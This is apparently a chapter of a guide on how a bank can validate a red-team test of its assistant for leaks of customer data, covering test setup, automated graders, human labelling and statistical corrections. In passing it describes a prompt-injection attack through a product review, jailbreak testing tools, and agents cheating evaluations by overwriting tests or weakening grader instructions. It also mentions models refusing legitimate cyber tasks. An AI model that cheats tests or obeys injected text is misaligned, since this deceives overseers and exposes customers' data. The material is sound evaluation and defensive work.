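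A useful entry in the record states the risk, the reason for not measuring it (more than just "out of scope"), what the bank does about it in the meantime, who accepted that arrangement, and what would make the bank reconsider. The bank should also distinguish risks it could measure but has decided not to, perhaps because of cost, from risks it knows no adequate way to measure. Testing in Polish belongs to the first group, because the bank would only need to pay for translation and a grader that reads Polish. An attacker who spends three months learning how the assistant behaves probably belongs to the second.

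The entry for indirect prompt injection through documents might read as follows. The 400 prompts do not cover this attack because version 2.3 cannot open attachments. The bank has disabled uploads, and the head of security accepted the remaining risk on a stated date. This entry expires the day anyone enables uploads, and the assistant may not read a customer's document until the bank has tested for this attack.

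## Setting up the tool and checking it on known cases

The bank now has a written claim, a limit and 400 prompts. It needs to verify the tool before relying on any score. Verification takes little effort compared with the later stages, and several well-known benchmarks would have failed it.

### Fixing the configuration

A score applies to only one configuration of the assistant and the tool, so staff should record that configuration before the formal run. The International Network asks evaluators to record the model version, the provider that serves it, the exact version of the test code and all the settings, including prompt templates and scoring rules. The bank would also record the assistant's own instructions, the state of its filters, a snapshot of the test database and the rule for calls that time out. It should also number the versions of the test. If someone corrects the grader's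 instructions between two runs, the first score comes from version 1.0.0 and the second from version 1.0.1, so anyone comparing them can see that a difference may come from the test rather than the assistant.

Each attempt also has to start from the same state. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) includes clearing all leftover data between tasks in its checklist for tests of AI agents, which are systems that use tools to complete tasks. KernelBench, a benchmark of code for graphics chips, left the correct answers in the chip's memory, where the code under test could read them. At the bank, the assistant might still have the conversation from prompt 211 in memory when prompt 212 arrives.

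Test environments sometimes contain cues that reveal the test to the model. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) mentions AgentHarm, a benchmark whose error messages displayed a file path containing the word "benchmark". Customer names like "Test User 17" could be a similar cue at the bank. The International Network advises evaluators to report any transcript in which a model mentions being in a test, though a model may detect the cues without mentioning them. A quick comparison with the developer's published scores can also reveal whether a provider is serving a degraded copy of the model.

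### Small runs and separate prompts for tuning

The first run should be tiny, perhaps five prompts sent five times each, so that staff can read all 25 exchanges in full, including the grader's input and decision. They may well find that the assistant isn't connected to the account records, or that the tool cuts off every response after 100 words. They can then alternate between small runs to fix faults and larger ones to check the fixes. Staff need to label every log with the run's purpose so that nobody later includes a debugging run in the final count.

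Some tuning is necessary at this stage, because a few prompts will be ambiguous and the first draft of the grader's instructions won't cover every case. But each change fits the test a little more closely to the prompts that staff were looking at when they made it. The International Network therefore recommends dividing the items into three sets with no overlap: two to five items for exploring, 70–80% for tuning, and 20–30% that nobody looks at until the tuning is over. Only the last set produces the reported score. The Network calls neglecting this split "one of the most common and consequential mistakes" in drawing out what a model can do. Its guide excludes red-team tests, but the reason for the split applies to them just as much.

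Suppose the bank tries twenty versions of the grader's instructions on the same 2,000 responses. All twenty are equally good and give 6% on average, but each result is off by an independent random amount with a standard deviation of 0.6 percentage points. The lowest of the twenty results will, on average, be about 1.9 standard deviations below the mean, or 4.9%. If the bank adopts the version with the lowest score, it meets its own limit even though the assistant has not improved and nobody meant to cheat. On fresh prompts, the same version would give about 6%.

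Holding back a quarter of the 400 prompts would leave only 100 for the reported score. The International Network treats its percentages as a rule of thumb, and the bank would do better to write another 100 prompts for tuning and keep all 400 for the reported score. The bank should separate the two sets by idea, because a reworded version of a trick from the tuning set is hardly new.

### Stubs with known answers

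A stub is a few lines of code that stand in for the assistant and return prepared responses. Staff know what the stub will return, so they know what score the tool should report.

| What the stub does | Correct result | What a wrong result would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses every request in one fixed sentence | 0% | The grader is reading the attack prompt instead of the response |
| Always reveals another customer's true record | 100% | The grader is missing leaks or never receives the responses |
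| Leaks only on the first of each five tries | 20% | A result of 100% means the tool counts prompts, and 0% may mean it keeps only the last try |
| Refuses in fifty different wordings, some containing masked card numbers | 0% | The grader depends on stock phrases or on anything that looks like a number |
| Fails on 200 calls and leaks on the other 1,800 | 100%, with 200 errors listed separately | A result of 90% means the tool counts errors as safe |

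A tool that fails either of the first two stubs is not ready for use. But passing both is not enough, because a grader that flags every response containing a digit would also pass them.

The stub that always leaks should fetch its data through the same account connection as the real assistant. Running it will then also identify prompts about customers who don't exist, because the stub has no data to leak for them. If 100 of the 400 prompts are like this, the score can't exceed 75%. Zhu and colleagues recommend a similar check for agent benchmarks, in which an automatic solver completes every task correctly to show that the tasks are possible.

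Even crude checks can find problems in a serious test. τ-bench, the customer service benchmark in which Princeton researchers found grading errors, fails one of these checks. It includes some impossible requests, such as changing a ticket that the airline's rules don't allow anyone to change. The right response is to leave the booking database as it was, and the benchmark checks little else on these tasks. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that returns only empty responses therefore passes 38% of the airline tasks, more than the 35% achieved by an agent based on GPT-4o.

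The bank's test has the same weakness in a more extreme form, because an assistant that never responds has a leak rate of 0%. That figure is accurate but useless, which is another reason to include the control requests from logged-in customers.

### Planted leaks

A real assistant may leak information in the middle of a helpful paragraph, where it is harder to spot than in a stub's output. For a harder check, the bank makes a copy of the assistant, fills the copy's database with invented customers, and alters the copy so that it leaks on 50 known prompts. Staff read the 50 responses to confirm that each contains a leak, then run the tool.

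In the example, the tool catches 41 of the 50, a detection rate of 82%. Fifty cases are not many, so the rate is uncertain. The Wilson interval, a standard method for proportions, is

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

With *p* = 0.82, *n* = 50 and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the interval runs from about 69% to 90%. Even if the tool had caught all 50, the lower end of the interval would be 93%.

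Staff should examine the nine misses more closely than the overall rate. Suppose that in 40 of the planted cases the assistant prints an account number, and in the other 10 it describes the customer in words. If the tool catches 39 of the first kind and 2 of the second, it catches 41 in total but misses 8 of the 10 leaks in words. The 82% then depends mostly on how many cases of each kind staff chose to plant. Staff should also find out whether the grader mislabelled each missed response or never received it, because the two faults need different repairs. After repairing the tool, they need to test it on new planted cases, because they used the original 50 to tune it.

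The detection rate can be used to correct the score only if real leaks resemble the planted ones, and nobody can confirm that from the planted cases alone. If the tool catches 82% of leaks and raises no false alarms, its 120 flags correspond to about 146 leaks, a rate of 7.3%. The ends of the interval give 6.7% and 8.7%.

People can only plant faults they have thought of. An attacker might guess a customer's postcode one character at a time and have the assistant confirm each guess. If no one at the bank has thought of that, the tool could miss every such leak and still have a measured detection rate of 82%. The test also starts from prompts known to cause a leak, so it doesn't show whether the tool would have generated them. A blind version helps somewhat with this second problem. One member of staff plants a weakness, such as obeying anybody who mentions a particular internal department,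 without telling the testers about it, and the testers then check whether the tool finds it.

### What comparisons of open-source tools have found

The bank may prefer an existing tool to its own code. Programs such as garak, PyRIT, Giskard and Promptfoo generate attacks and grade the results. Inspect and Moonshot are more general frameworks for running evaluations, with ready-made code for querying models, handling errors and keeping logs. The International Network recommends using a framework because home-made code is more likely to contain mistakes. The bank still needs the stubs to connect the framework to its own assistant and grader.

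Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) provide the most recent evidence on whether such tools find weaknesses. In *GreyZone*, they ran PyRIT, Promptfoo, Dreadnode and DeepTeam against ten open-source agent applications in 46 scenarios. Each scenario specifies a security rule to break, what the attacker can reach, and an independent check of whether the attack worked. In one, the attacker posts a product review designed to make a shopping assistant email a customer's details to a seller. The check looks for real customer data in the outgoing mail. An agent's own statement that it disclosed something does not count as a successful attack.

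Each tool completed three valid runs per scenario, or 138 in total. PyRIT, Promptfoo and Dreadnode each succeeded in 35 runs (25.4%) and DeepTeam in 29 (21.0%). These percentages are not detection rates like the bank's 82%, because nobody knows how many of the 46 scenarios contain a weakness an attacker could exploit. At least 18 do, because at least one tool succeeded in each of them. PyRIT and Dreadnode each found 15 of the 18, Promptfoo 14 and DeepTeam 12. The other three tools also found all 12 of DeepTeam's. Four of the 18 weaknesses each appeared in only one run of one tool. A bank that ran a single tool once could easily have missed all four.

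No tool succeeded in any of the 14 scenarios in three of the applications, including a banking assistant. Zhou and colleagues caution against concluding that those applications are secure. The attacks may have been too weak, since the tools had only ten messages in a direct conversation, or one chance to place a text for the agent to read. The banking assistant also had only two scenarios. All four tools used GPT models to write their attacks, so they may miss the same weaknesses, which makes their shared failure weaker evidence of security than four independent failures would be.

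A tool that provokes a leak must also detect it. Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) tested garak's detection in *When Scanners Lie*. They collected about 23,000 responses from three models in 25 categories of attack, then graded the same responses with garak's default detectors, most of which are fixed rules, and with a language model. The two graders disagreed on more than 5% of responses in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half of the responses in six.

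To estimate which was right, Erez and colleagues had another language model label the responses in those 22 categories. The default detectors matched its labels 72% of the time, compared with 89% for the language model grader. The detectors' accuracy varied widely by category. It was 20.7% for generating malware and only 2% for a category called Misleading, where almost every label was the wrong way round. A tool with such a detector would rank a safe model below an unsafe one.

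However, the default detectors did better in four categories, including Leak Replay, where they were right 88% of the time and the language model grader 79%. So the bank shouldn't assume that a language model is the better grader for every kind of leak. Overall accuracy was highest (89.9%) when Erez and colleagues replaced 17 of the detectors, and slightly lower when they replaced all of them. All of these accuracy figures depend on using a language model as the reference. The only human check on that reference was by one of the researchers, who labelled 200 responses and agreed with it on 93% of them.

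Different tools can give very different results for the same model. Brokman, Hofman and colleagues (2024), in *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners*, ran four tools on four models and labelled over 1,000 responses by hand. For jailbreak attacks on GPT-4o, garak reported a success rate of 55%, CyberSecEval 48.6%, PyRIT 9% and Giskard 7.8%. The tools sent different prompts, so the rates need not have matched, but a buyer who saw only one rate would have judged the model very differently depending on which tool produced it. The error rate in detecting successful attacks reached 37%.

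Some of the causes were trivial. One rule treated the word "unethical" as a sign of refusal, so it passed a response in which the model said it was willing to produce unethical content. Another rule expected a colon after a name and missed a successful attack because the model had left the colon out. The tools have changed a great deal since 2024 and these rates no longer describe them, but a bank's rule-based grader could still have this kind of fault.

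### Faults in published benchmarks

Even widely used tests can be faulty. Zhu and colleagues applied their checklist to ten popular agent benchmarks. Seven had faults in their tasks, which meant an agent could pass without the relevant ability or fail despite having it. Seven had faults in how they judged the outcome, and all ten had gaps in their reporting. They also measured the effects of several faults besides the one in τ-bench, including some in CVE-Bench, a security benchmark they used as a separate case study.

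| Benchmark | Fault | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer (programming) | Agents can overwrite the files that test their work | An agent can score 100% without solving a task |
| CVE-Bench (attacks on websites) | The grader looks for a command in a log without checking that the command ran | 32.5 percentage points too high |
| KernelBench (code for graphics chips) | The tests vary the numbers but not the shape or layout of the data | About 31 points too high |
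| WebArena (using websites) | Text matching ignores irrelevant additions, and a language model grader accepts some empty answers | 1.4% to 5.2% too high |
| OSWorld (using a computer, browser tasks only) | Websites changed after the benchmark's release, which broke 13 of 46 tasks | 28 points too low |

CVE-Bench's grader counted a sign of the event instead of the event itself. The bank's leak detector might make a similar mistake by counting any string that looks like an account number as a leak. OSWorld shows that a benchmark can go wrong as it ages, even if nobody edits it.

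Zhu and colleagues found another fault in CVE-Bench because agents succeeded at one type of attack suspiciously often. The agents could reach a server directly when they were supposed to make the website contact it. Fixing this lowered success rates by 10%. The bank can look for similar outliers. If 24 prompts work on all five tries, they reveal either its most serious weaknesses or faults in the grader, so somebody should read those responses first.

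### Reading the logs

Many of these faults don't show in the final score. To find them, someone has to examine the logs, the full records of what the model received, what it did and how the grader judged it. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, show this with the airline part of τ-bench. They looked for tasks that nearly every agent failed and tasks on which the more capable agents did worse than the less capable ones. They also gave language models the full record of each attempt, without the official result, and asked whether the attempt should have counted as correct. They then checked each task by hand.

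Of the 50 tasks, 25 were faulty. In nine, the official answer contradicted the airline policy that the agent had to follow. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading. When Kirgis and colleagues excluded all 25, the share of tasks that an agent solved on all five tries rose from 20.8% to 40.0%, averaged across 13 agents. Some of the rise was inevitable, because they had searched for faults among the tasks with the lowest scores, and removing hard tasks raises the average. But they had confirmed the faults by hand, and it is unfair to mark an agent down for following the policy.

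Together with the earlier finding by Zhu and colleagues, this means that τ-bench could pass an agent that did nothing and fail one that did the job properly. These errors make weak and strong agents look more alike than they are, rather than cancelling out.

Logs can also contain evidence of things the score doesn't measure. On 13 of the sound tasks, a simulated customer presses the agent to break the airline's policy. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored similarly on the benchmark, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in, which would matter to a bank choosing a model for its assistant.

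Dubois and colleagues, who include staff of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI, describe how to carry out such an analysis. In their example, models attempted 40 cybersecurity challenges ten times each and did worse than expected. The researchers read some of the failed attempts and saw models calling a step too dangerous or stopping halfway. A search for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous" found a few of these refusals but missed others, because models refuse in many ways. The low score therefore partly reflected the models' unwillingness to do the tasks, although the test was supposed to measure ability.

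They recommend reading some carefully chosen transcripts in full before automating anything. For the bank, a good selection would include flagged and unflagged responses, prompts that worked on two or three tries out of five, and responses that ended at the length limit. Rare but serious categories should make up a larger share of the selection than of the data. The selection doesn't need to be representative, because its purpose is to find faults in the tool. The staff can't use it to estimate the grader's error rate, which requires a sample drawn with known probabilities.

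One objection is that nobody can read thousands of long transcripts, and that a language model used to read them would be a second grader with the same problems as the first. Kirgis and colleagues answer that finding one specific behaviour in a transcript is much easier than performing the task, and that people should check the model's labels on cases that were not used to write its instructions. This answer is reasonable for narrow questions, such as whether a response was cut off, but less convincing for broad ones, such as whether an agent behaved safely.

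The accuracy required of the reader also depends on the purpose. If the bank is searching for a single catastrophic leak, each false alarm takes only a few minutes to check, so the instructions should minimize misses. If it wants to state how often something happens, false alarms and misses both matter.

### Models that exploit the test

Some scores are wrong because the model passed in a way that the test's designers did not intend. NIST regards this as a particular problem for agents, because an agent that can run code or use the internet has many more ways to pass. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, report on CAISI's search of its past evaluations for such cases. In one type, which they call solution contamination, the agent solves a task with information that would not be available in the realistic setting that the test imitates. Kirgis and colleagues collected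 other cases in which agents changed the scoring code or exploited bugs in it.

Spot checks often miss rare behaviour, as NIST points out. If a model cheats in 1% of its runs, someone who reads 50 runs at random has about a 60% chance of seeing no cheating. CAISI therefore built a language model tool to search the transcripts, and people confirmed each case of successful cheating it reported. This removes false alarms from the published figures but cannot recover cases the tool missed. NIST presents the results as detections by its current tool.

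In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, UK AISI also uses a language model to monitor each run, and counts a run as cheating if the tested model leaves the permitted scope or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. To estimate how much cheating the monitor misses, UK AISI's researchers ran it on examples that people had already identified. This is the same method as the bank's test with 50 planted leaks, and it has the same limitation, because the known examples are the ones people noticed. UK AISI therefore describes its cheating rates as lower bounds.

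A hypothetical public league table reports that four models cheat in 1%, 4%, 8% and 60% of their runs. Anyone relying on such rates should look for both the share of known cheating that the detector misses and the share of its flags that human reviewers reject. Detector error is unlikely to explain the gap between 1% and 60%, but it could explain the gap between 4% and 8% if the detector recognised the second model's way of cheating twice as often as the first's.

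The bank's assistant has little opportunity to cheat because it can only send messages and look up accounts, but a coding agent that works on the assistant has far more. If engineers ask the agent to bring the leak rate below 5%, it could make the grader's instructions more lenient or delete the prompts that cause leaks. The bank should keep the instructions and prompts where the agent cannot change them, and confirm before the final run that the files match the recorded version.

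## Checking the automated grader against human judgement

Stubs and planted leaks test the grader on responses that staff prepared. The formal run produces 2,000 new responses, and the grader flags 120 of them. People have to read some of the responses and compare their verdicts with the grader's to estimate how many of the 120 are real leaks and how many leaks the grader missed among the other 1,880. The International Network recommends this check for all automated scoring and considers it one of the most important changes in procedure when grading is automated.

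### How graders work and how they fail

A rule-based grader applies a fixed test to the text of each response. A rule that flags any eight digits in a row, the length of a British account number, would raise many false alarms and miss a real account number with spaces in it. A better rule would look up each name and number in the response in the test database and flag those that belong to another customer. It would still miss leaks described in words.

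Rules are cheap to run and give the same verdict every time, but they respond to particular strings of characters, whatever the response means. In *Style Over Substance*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested eight graders, including a rule that searches for refusal phrases. They added one compliant-sounding sentence to the start of each of 287 refusals that the rule had classified correctly, and the rule then marked all 287 as unsafe.

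A language model grader receives a prompt containing the definition of a leak, the attack, the assistant's response and, ideally, the relevant customer records. It returns a label, often with a short explanation, and the tool extracts the label. This kind of grader can recognise a leak phrased in ordinary words, but it can go wrong in more ways. Without the records, it cannot check whether a plausible address is real. Its label may also contradict its explanation. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a grader that labelled an outcome an outright refusal after noting that the agent had started a harmful task.

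An automated grader can also give different verdicts on the same reply. Zhou and colleagues had most of their graders score the same replies three times, with the temperature at zero to minimise randomness. GPT-4o-mini gave inconsistent verdicts on 0.5% of the replies and DeepSeek-Chat on 4.8%.

The bank could sensibly combine the two by applying the database rule first and then using a language model to check whatever the rule doesn't flag. It would then need to validate the combined grader, because that is what produces the score.

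### Collecting the human labels

Before they start, the reviewers need a written rubric that applies the bank's definition of a leak to awkward cases. The bank's claim covers only true personal data, so an invented account number is not a leak, and neither is a fully masked card number. The rubric also has to settle disputed cases, such as whether the last four digits of a real card count as a leak. The reviewers need access to the test database too, because they can't tell from the response alone whether the data is true.

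At least two people should label each response without seeing each other's verdicts or the grader's. The staff should shuffle flagged and unflagged responses together, because reviewers who know the grader flagged a response may look harder for a leak. In an international test of AI agents, Seah and colleagues kept the graders' verdicts off the main annotation sheet for this reason, after feedback on an earlier round.

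The responses should come from the system under test, preferably from the run that produced the score. The bank's reviewers read all 120 flagged responses and a random 470 of the 1,880 unflagged ones. They needed the unflagged responses to find leaks the grader had missed.

The next step is to compare the reviewers with each other. Suppose the bank's two reviewers agree on 576 of the 590 responses, or 97.6%. Much of that agreement would occur even if they labelled at random, because most responses are harmless. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. NIST's *Metrology Center* gives the formula as

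kappa = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each person uses each label. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. If one reviewer finds 66 leaks and the other 64, *p*ₑ is about 80% and kappa is about 0.88, which is high. The reviewers then discuss the 14 disputed responses, or a third person decides them.

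A grader's agreement with people should be judged against how well people agree with each other. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of whether models respond acceptably to prompts that involve risks to children, uses a panel of three language models as its grader. The panel's kappa against parents' labels was 0.55. When a second parent relabelled 30 of the prompts, the kappa between the two sets of human labels was 0.52. The panel therefore agreed with parents about as well as parents agreed with each other, although 30 prompts are too few to estimate the second figure precisely. If the bank's reviewers had a kappa of 0.52 with each other, the bank should rewrite the rubric before concluding that the grader is at fault.

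### The error rates of the bank's grader

The reviewers confirm 62 of the 120 flagged responses as leaks, so the other 58 are false alarms. They also read 470 of the 1,880 unflagged responses and find 4 leaks. Since they read a quarter of the unflagged responses, the estimate for all 1,880 is 16 leaks.

| | Leak | No leak | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 62 | 58 | 120 |
| Not flagged | 16 (estimated) | 1,864 | 1,880 |
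| Total | 78 | 1,922 | 2,000 |

The estimated leak rate is 78 in 2,000, or 3.9%. The grader overestimated the rate at 6% because it raised 58 false alarms and missed only about 16 leaks.

Several measures of the grader's quality come from the same table.

| Measure | Meaning | Result for the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | The share of real leaks that the grader flags | 62 / 78, about 79% |
| Specificity | The share of harmless responses that it leaves unflagged | 1,864 / 1,922, about 97% |
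| Precision | The share of flagged responses that are real leaks | 62 / 120, about 52% |
| Raw agreement | The share of all responses on which the grader and the reviewers agree | 1,926 / 2,000, about 96% |
| Cohen's kappa | Their agreement after the correction for chance | About 0.61 |

The least certain number in the calculation is the 4 missed leaks found in the sample of 470 responses. A different random sample of the same size might have contained 2 or 7. A standard 95% interval for 4 in 470 runs from about 0.23% to 2.2%, which corresponds to between 4 and 41 missed leaks among the 1,880. Adding the 62 confirmed leaks gives a rate between roughly 3.3% and 5.1%. The grader's sensitivity is even less certain and could be anywhere from 60% to 93%.

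So the assistant doesn't clearly meet the 5% limit. It passes if the bank decided in advance that only the best estimate must be below the limit, but fails if the bank decided that the whole range must be. The range would also be wider if it included the uncertainty from the choice of prompts. The bank could remove the uncertainty about missed leaks by reading the remaining 1,410 unflagged responses. At a minute each, that would take one person about three working days, which is little work for deciding whether to launch a product to every retail customer.

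### Why a high agreement rate can mislead

When failures are rare, almost any grader that rarely flags responses will score well on raw agreement. The bank's grader agrees with the expert reviewers 96% of the time, but a grader that never flagged anything would also score 96%, because it would agree with them on all 1,922 harmless responses.

Kappa distinguishes the useless grader, which scores exactly 0, from the bank's, which scores 0.61. But kappa also depends on how common leaks are. If half of the responses were leaks, a grader with the same sensitivity and specificity as the bank's would have a kappa of 0.76 and a precision of 96%, up from 52%. Validation sets often contain roughly equal numbers of good and bad responses, so a vendor's precision figure may be far higher than the grader's precision on a system that rarely fails.

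A single agreement figure also doesn't show which way the grader errs. In *CI-Work* (2026), a benchmark of whether workplace agents use sensitive information they shouldn't, the language model grader matched the human consensus in 88% of cases. In 38 of the 43 mismatches, it missed a use of sensitive information that people saw. *CI-Work* therefore describes its leak rates as a lower bound. The bank's grader errs in the other direction, so its raw rate is too high.

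A validation report should give sensitivity and specificity separately, or their complements, the false negative and false positive rates, as *Know Thy Judge* (2025) does for safety graders. It should also give the number of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives, so that readers can calculate other measures.

### Correcting the score with known error rates

The bank plans to test a new version of the assistant every month and doesn't want to read 590 responses each time. If it knows the grader's sensitivity and specificity, it can correct the flagged rate without new labels. The flagged rate has two parts, the real leaks that the grader catches and the harmless responses that it flags by mistake:

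flagged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and epidemiologists use it to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language model graders. With the bank's figures, it gives (0.06 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.79 + 0.97 − 1), or 3.9%, the same as the direct estimate.

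The correction is right only if the grader has the same error rates on the new version. If next month's assistant also has a flagged rate of 6% and the grader's sensitivity is still 79%, the true leak rate depends heavily on the grader's specificity.

| Specificity on the new version | Estimated leak rate |
|---|---|
| 98% | 5.2% |
| 97% | 3.9% |
| 96% | 2.7% |
| 95% | 1.4% |
| 94% | 0% |

At a specificity of 94%, the grader flags 6% of harmless responses, so a flagged rate of 6% is consistent with no leaks at all. Specificity could fall this far if the new version started to quote masked card numbers when it refused a request. If the bank kept using 97%, it would report a leak rate of 3.9% for an assistant that never leaked. If specificity instead rose by one point to 98%, the estimated leak rate would be over the limit. If specificity fell below 94%, the formula would give a negative leak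 rate, which would at least be an obvious sign of a problem.

Even if the error rates haven't changed, the bank knows them only from a limited number of labels. Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance of the corrected rate as

[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − *θ*)² *q*₀(1 − *q*₀)/*m*₀ + *θ*² *q*₁(1 − *q*₁)/*m*₁] / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)²

where *p* is the flagged rate among *n* responses, *θ* is the corrected rate, *q*₀ is the specificity measured on *m*₀ harmless responses, and *q*₁ is the sensitivity measured on *m*₁ leaks. If the bank had measured its 97% on 200 harmless responses and its 79% on 100 leaks, the 95% interval, with the small-sample adjustments that Lee and colleagues recommend, would run from 0% to about 7%. That is too wide to be of any use against a limit of 5%.

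More than four-fifths of that variance comes from the specificity. When leaks are rare, the bank should therefore label more harmless responses than leaks. Lee and colleagues derive a rule for dividing the labels, which gives about six harmless responses for every leak with the bank's figures. Staff might well do the opposite, because collecting examples of leaks feels more useful.

### How much error rates change

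The case for reusing error rates rests on their staying roughly constant, and several experiments have found that they don't.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measured how well the same graders judged two different models' answers to exam questions. It used Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. A perfect grader has a J of 1, and one that guesses has a J of 0. The correction formula divides by J, so a low value magnifies any error in the rates. The bank's grader has a J of 0.76. On biology questions, a grader based on Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 for the answers of Qwen 2.5 7B, but only 0.09 for those of Gemma 3 12B. On mathematics questions, the gap was smaller and could have been due to chance.

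Using one model's error rates for both models can do more harm than leaving the scores uncorrected. In one of Fiedler's comparisons, the corrected scores made the better model look worse, with apparent confidence. He recommends first measuring J separately for each model. If the two values clearly differ, the evaluator can't use the same error rates for both. Even if they don't, a small undetected difference could reverse a close comparison. The bank would therefore need some new labels each month just to check whether the old ones still apply.

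A grader's accuracy also depends on the type of attack. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected 6,642 human labels on responses to harmful requests, covering four target models and five attack methods, and tested four widely used safety graders. On a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, the graders' average accuracy was only slightly better than chance. One grader correctly judged 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's responses to direct requests, but 58% of those from a larger Gemma model.

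Those figures exaggerate how badly the graders would do in an ordinary test, because the researchers saved effort by labelling only responses that another automated grader had already flagged. This excluded the plain refusals that are easy to judge. The bank therefore shouldn't conclude that its own grader is no better than chance. But the attack success rate depends on the flagged responses, and the experiment shows that graders can be very poor at telling real successes from false alarms in that group.

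The same researchers found that the grader's mistakes make some attacks look more successful than they are. One of the five methods, Best-of-N, sends many random variations of a request and counts as successful if the grader flags any of the responses. In one comparison, it had the highest success rate before the researchers corrected for false alarms and the lowest afterwards. The bank's test has a mild version of this problem. With a specificity of 97%, and if the grader's errors are independent, a prompt that never causes a leak still has a 14% chance of being flagged at least once in five tries, and would have a 78% chance in fifty. False alarms therefore inflate the share of prompts that work at least once much more than the share of attempts that work.

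Style alone can change a grader's verdict. Zhou and colleagues took 300 harmful replies and 300 refusals from a public collection and added one of nine fixed pieces of text before or after each, without changing the reply itself. Most graders' verdicts hardly changed, but a few graders had specific weaknesses. When a harmful reply began with a brief refusal, GPT-4o-mini changed 19.9% of its correct "unsafe" verdicts to "safe", while Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.4%. Llama Guard 4, a model built for moderation, changed 12.3% of its verdicts when the added text falsely claimed that the reply was for a university course. In the privacy category, which is the closest to the bank's test, it changed 35%.

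Asking GPT-4o-mini three times and taking the majority verdict barely helped, because it made most of the same errors each time. A different grading prompt, which told the model to ignore tone, disclaimers and framing and judge only the harmful content, reduced the 19.9% to 1.7%. The original prompt already included a warning that a refusal followed by harmful detail was unsafe, so even a reasonable-looking instruction needs testing. The bank can run a similar test with little effort by adding an apology to the beginning of each of its 62 confirmed leaks and counting how many the grader still flags.

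A grader's error rate can also change with the language. Seah and colleagues tested two agents in nine languages on tasks involving fraud and leaks of sensitive information, with 156 tasks per language. The larger of their two graders disagreed with human annotators on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller on 23% to 41%. Disagreement was generally highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The graders were usually more lenient than people, for instance when an agent started on a malicious request and then paused to ask a question. In Mandarin, however, both were stricter. If the bank extends its test to Polish, it can't assume that the grader's English error rates still apply or that the errors go in the same direction.

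Automated graders can also agree closely with people. In *AgentCIScope* (2026), which tests whether agents leak protected information, a language model grader agreed with human annotators on 46 of 50 tasks (kappa 0.83) and on 95.5% of 157 individual pieces of protected information (kappa 0.89). *AgentCIScope* attributes this largely to clear privacy rules for each task and to requiring the grader to point to the leaked content. The bank could adopt both practices by giving the grader a list of the data each response must not contain and requiring it to quote any that it finds.

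### Prediction-powered inference

Since error rates change, the safest labels are those from the run being scored. Prediction-powered inference is a way of combining a small number of such labels with the grader's verdicts on everything. In its simplest form, the estimate is

true rate = the grader's rate on all responses + the average of (human label − grader label) in the labelled sample

where each label is 1 for a leak and 0 otherwise. Suppose the bank labels a random 400 of its 2,000 responses. The grader flagged 26 of them (6.5%), and reviewers find 17 leaks (4.25%). In the sample, the grader's rate is 2.25 percentage points too high, so the estimate for the whole run is 6% minus 2.25 points, or 3.75%.

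A refinement called PPI++ controls how much the grader counts. Fiedler writes it as

true rate = human rate in the sample + *λ* × (grader's rate on all responses − grader's rate in the sample)

If *λ* is 0, the estimate uses only the human labels, and if *λ* is 1, it is the same as the simple version. The software chooses the *λ* that minimises the estimate's variance, so a poor grader has little influence. In Fiedler's simulations, PPI++ remained dependable as the grader's quality fell, while the Rogan–Gladen correction with shared error rates became badly biased.

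The simple formula needs new labels for each system, and they have to come from a random sample. If the bank used a set that was half leaks and half harmless responses, the grader would flag about 41% of it and the reviewers 50%. The formula would then add 9 points to the 6% and give a leak rate of 15%. The Rogan–Gladen correction avoids this problem because it needs only the grader's two error rates. Lee and colleagues therefore prefer it when the labelled set and the test set contain different shares of correct answers. The choice depends on which assumption the bank can defend. The bank can ensure that the sample is random by drawing it that way, but the correction relies on the grader's error rates staying the same for a new version, which the bank can't guarantee.

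Human labels alone are sometimes better than either method. Lee and colleagues compared estimating the rate with a corrected grader to estimating it directly from the same number of human labels. They tried seven language models as graders. None was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to have the lower variance on a benchmark of users' preferences between chatbots, and one was accurate enough on another benchmark. The bank's grader would not be accurate enough by their large-sample criterion.

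The grader is still useful for deciding which responses to read. In the bank's original design, reviewers read all 120 flagged responses and a quarter of the rest, which gives a standard error from sampling of about 0.4 percentage points. If they had instead read 590 responses chosen at random and applied the simple version of prediction-powered inference, the standard error would have been about 0.8 percentage points. Reading every flagged response is efficient because most of the leaks are among them.

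### Graders that favour related models

A bank that compares two assistants may use a grader from the same developer as one of them. Studies of graders that rate answer quality suggest that this can bias the comparison. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), language models ranked answers to medical questions, including their own. Every model ranked its own answer higher than the other judges did. Comparing judges on the same answer matters because a model might rank its own answers above others simply because they are better. Even Qwen, whose answers came first in fewer than 1% of all judgements, ranked its own answers higher than the other judges did.

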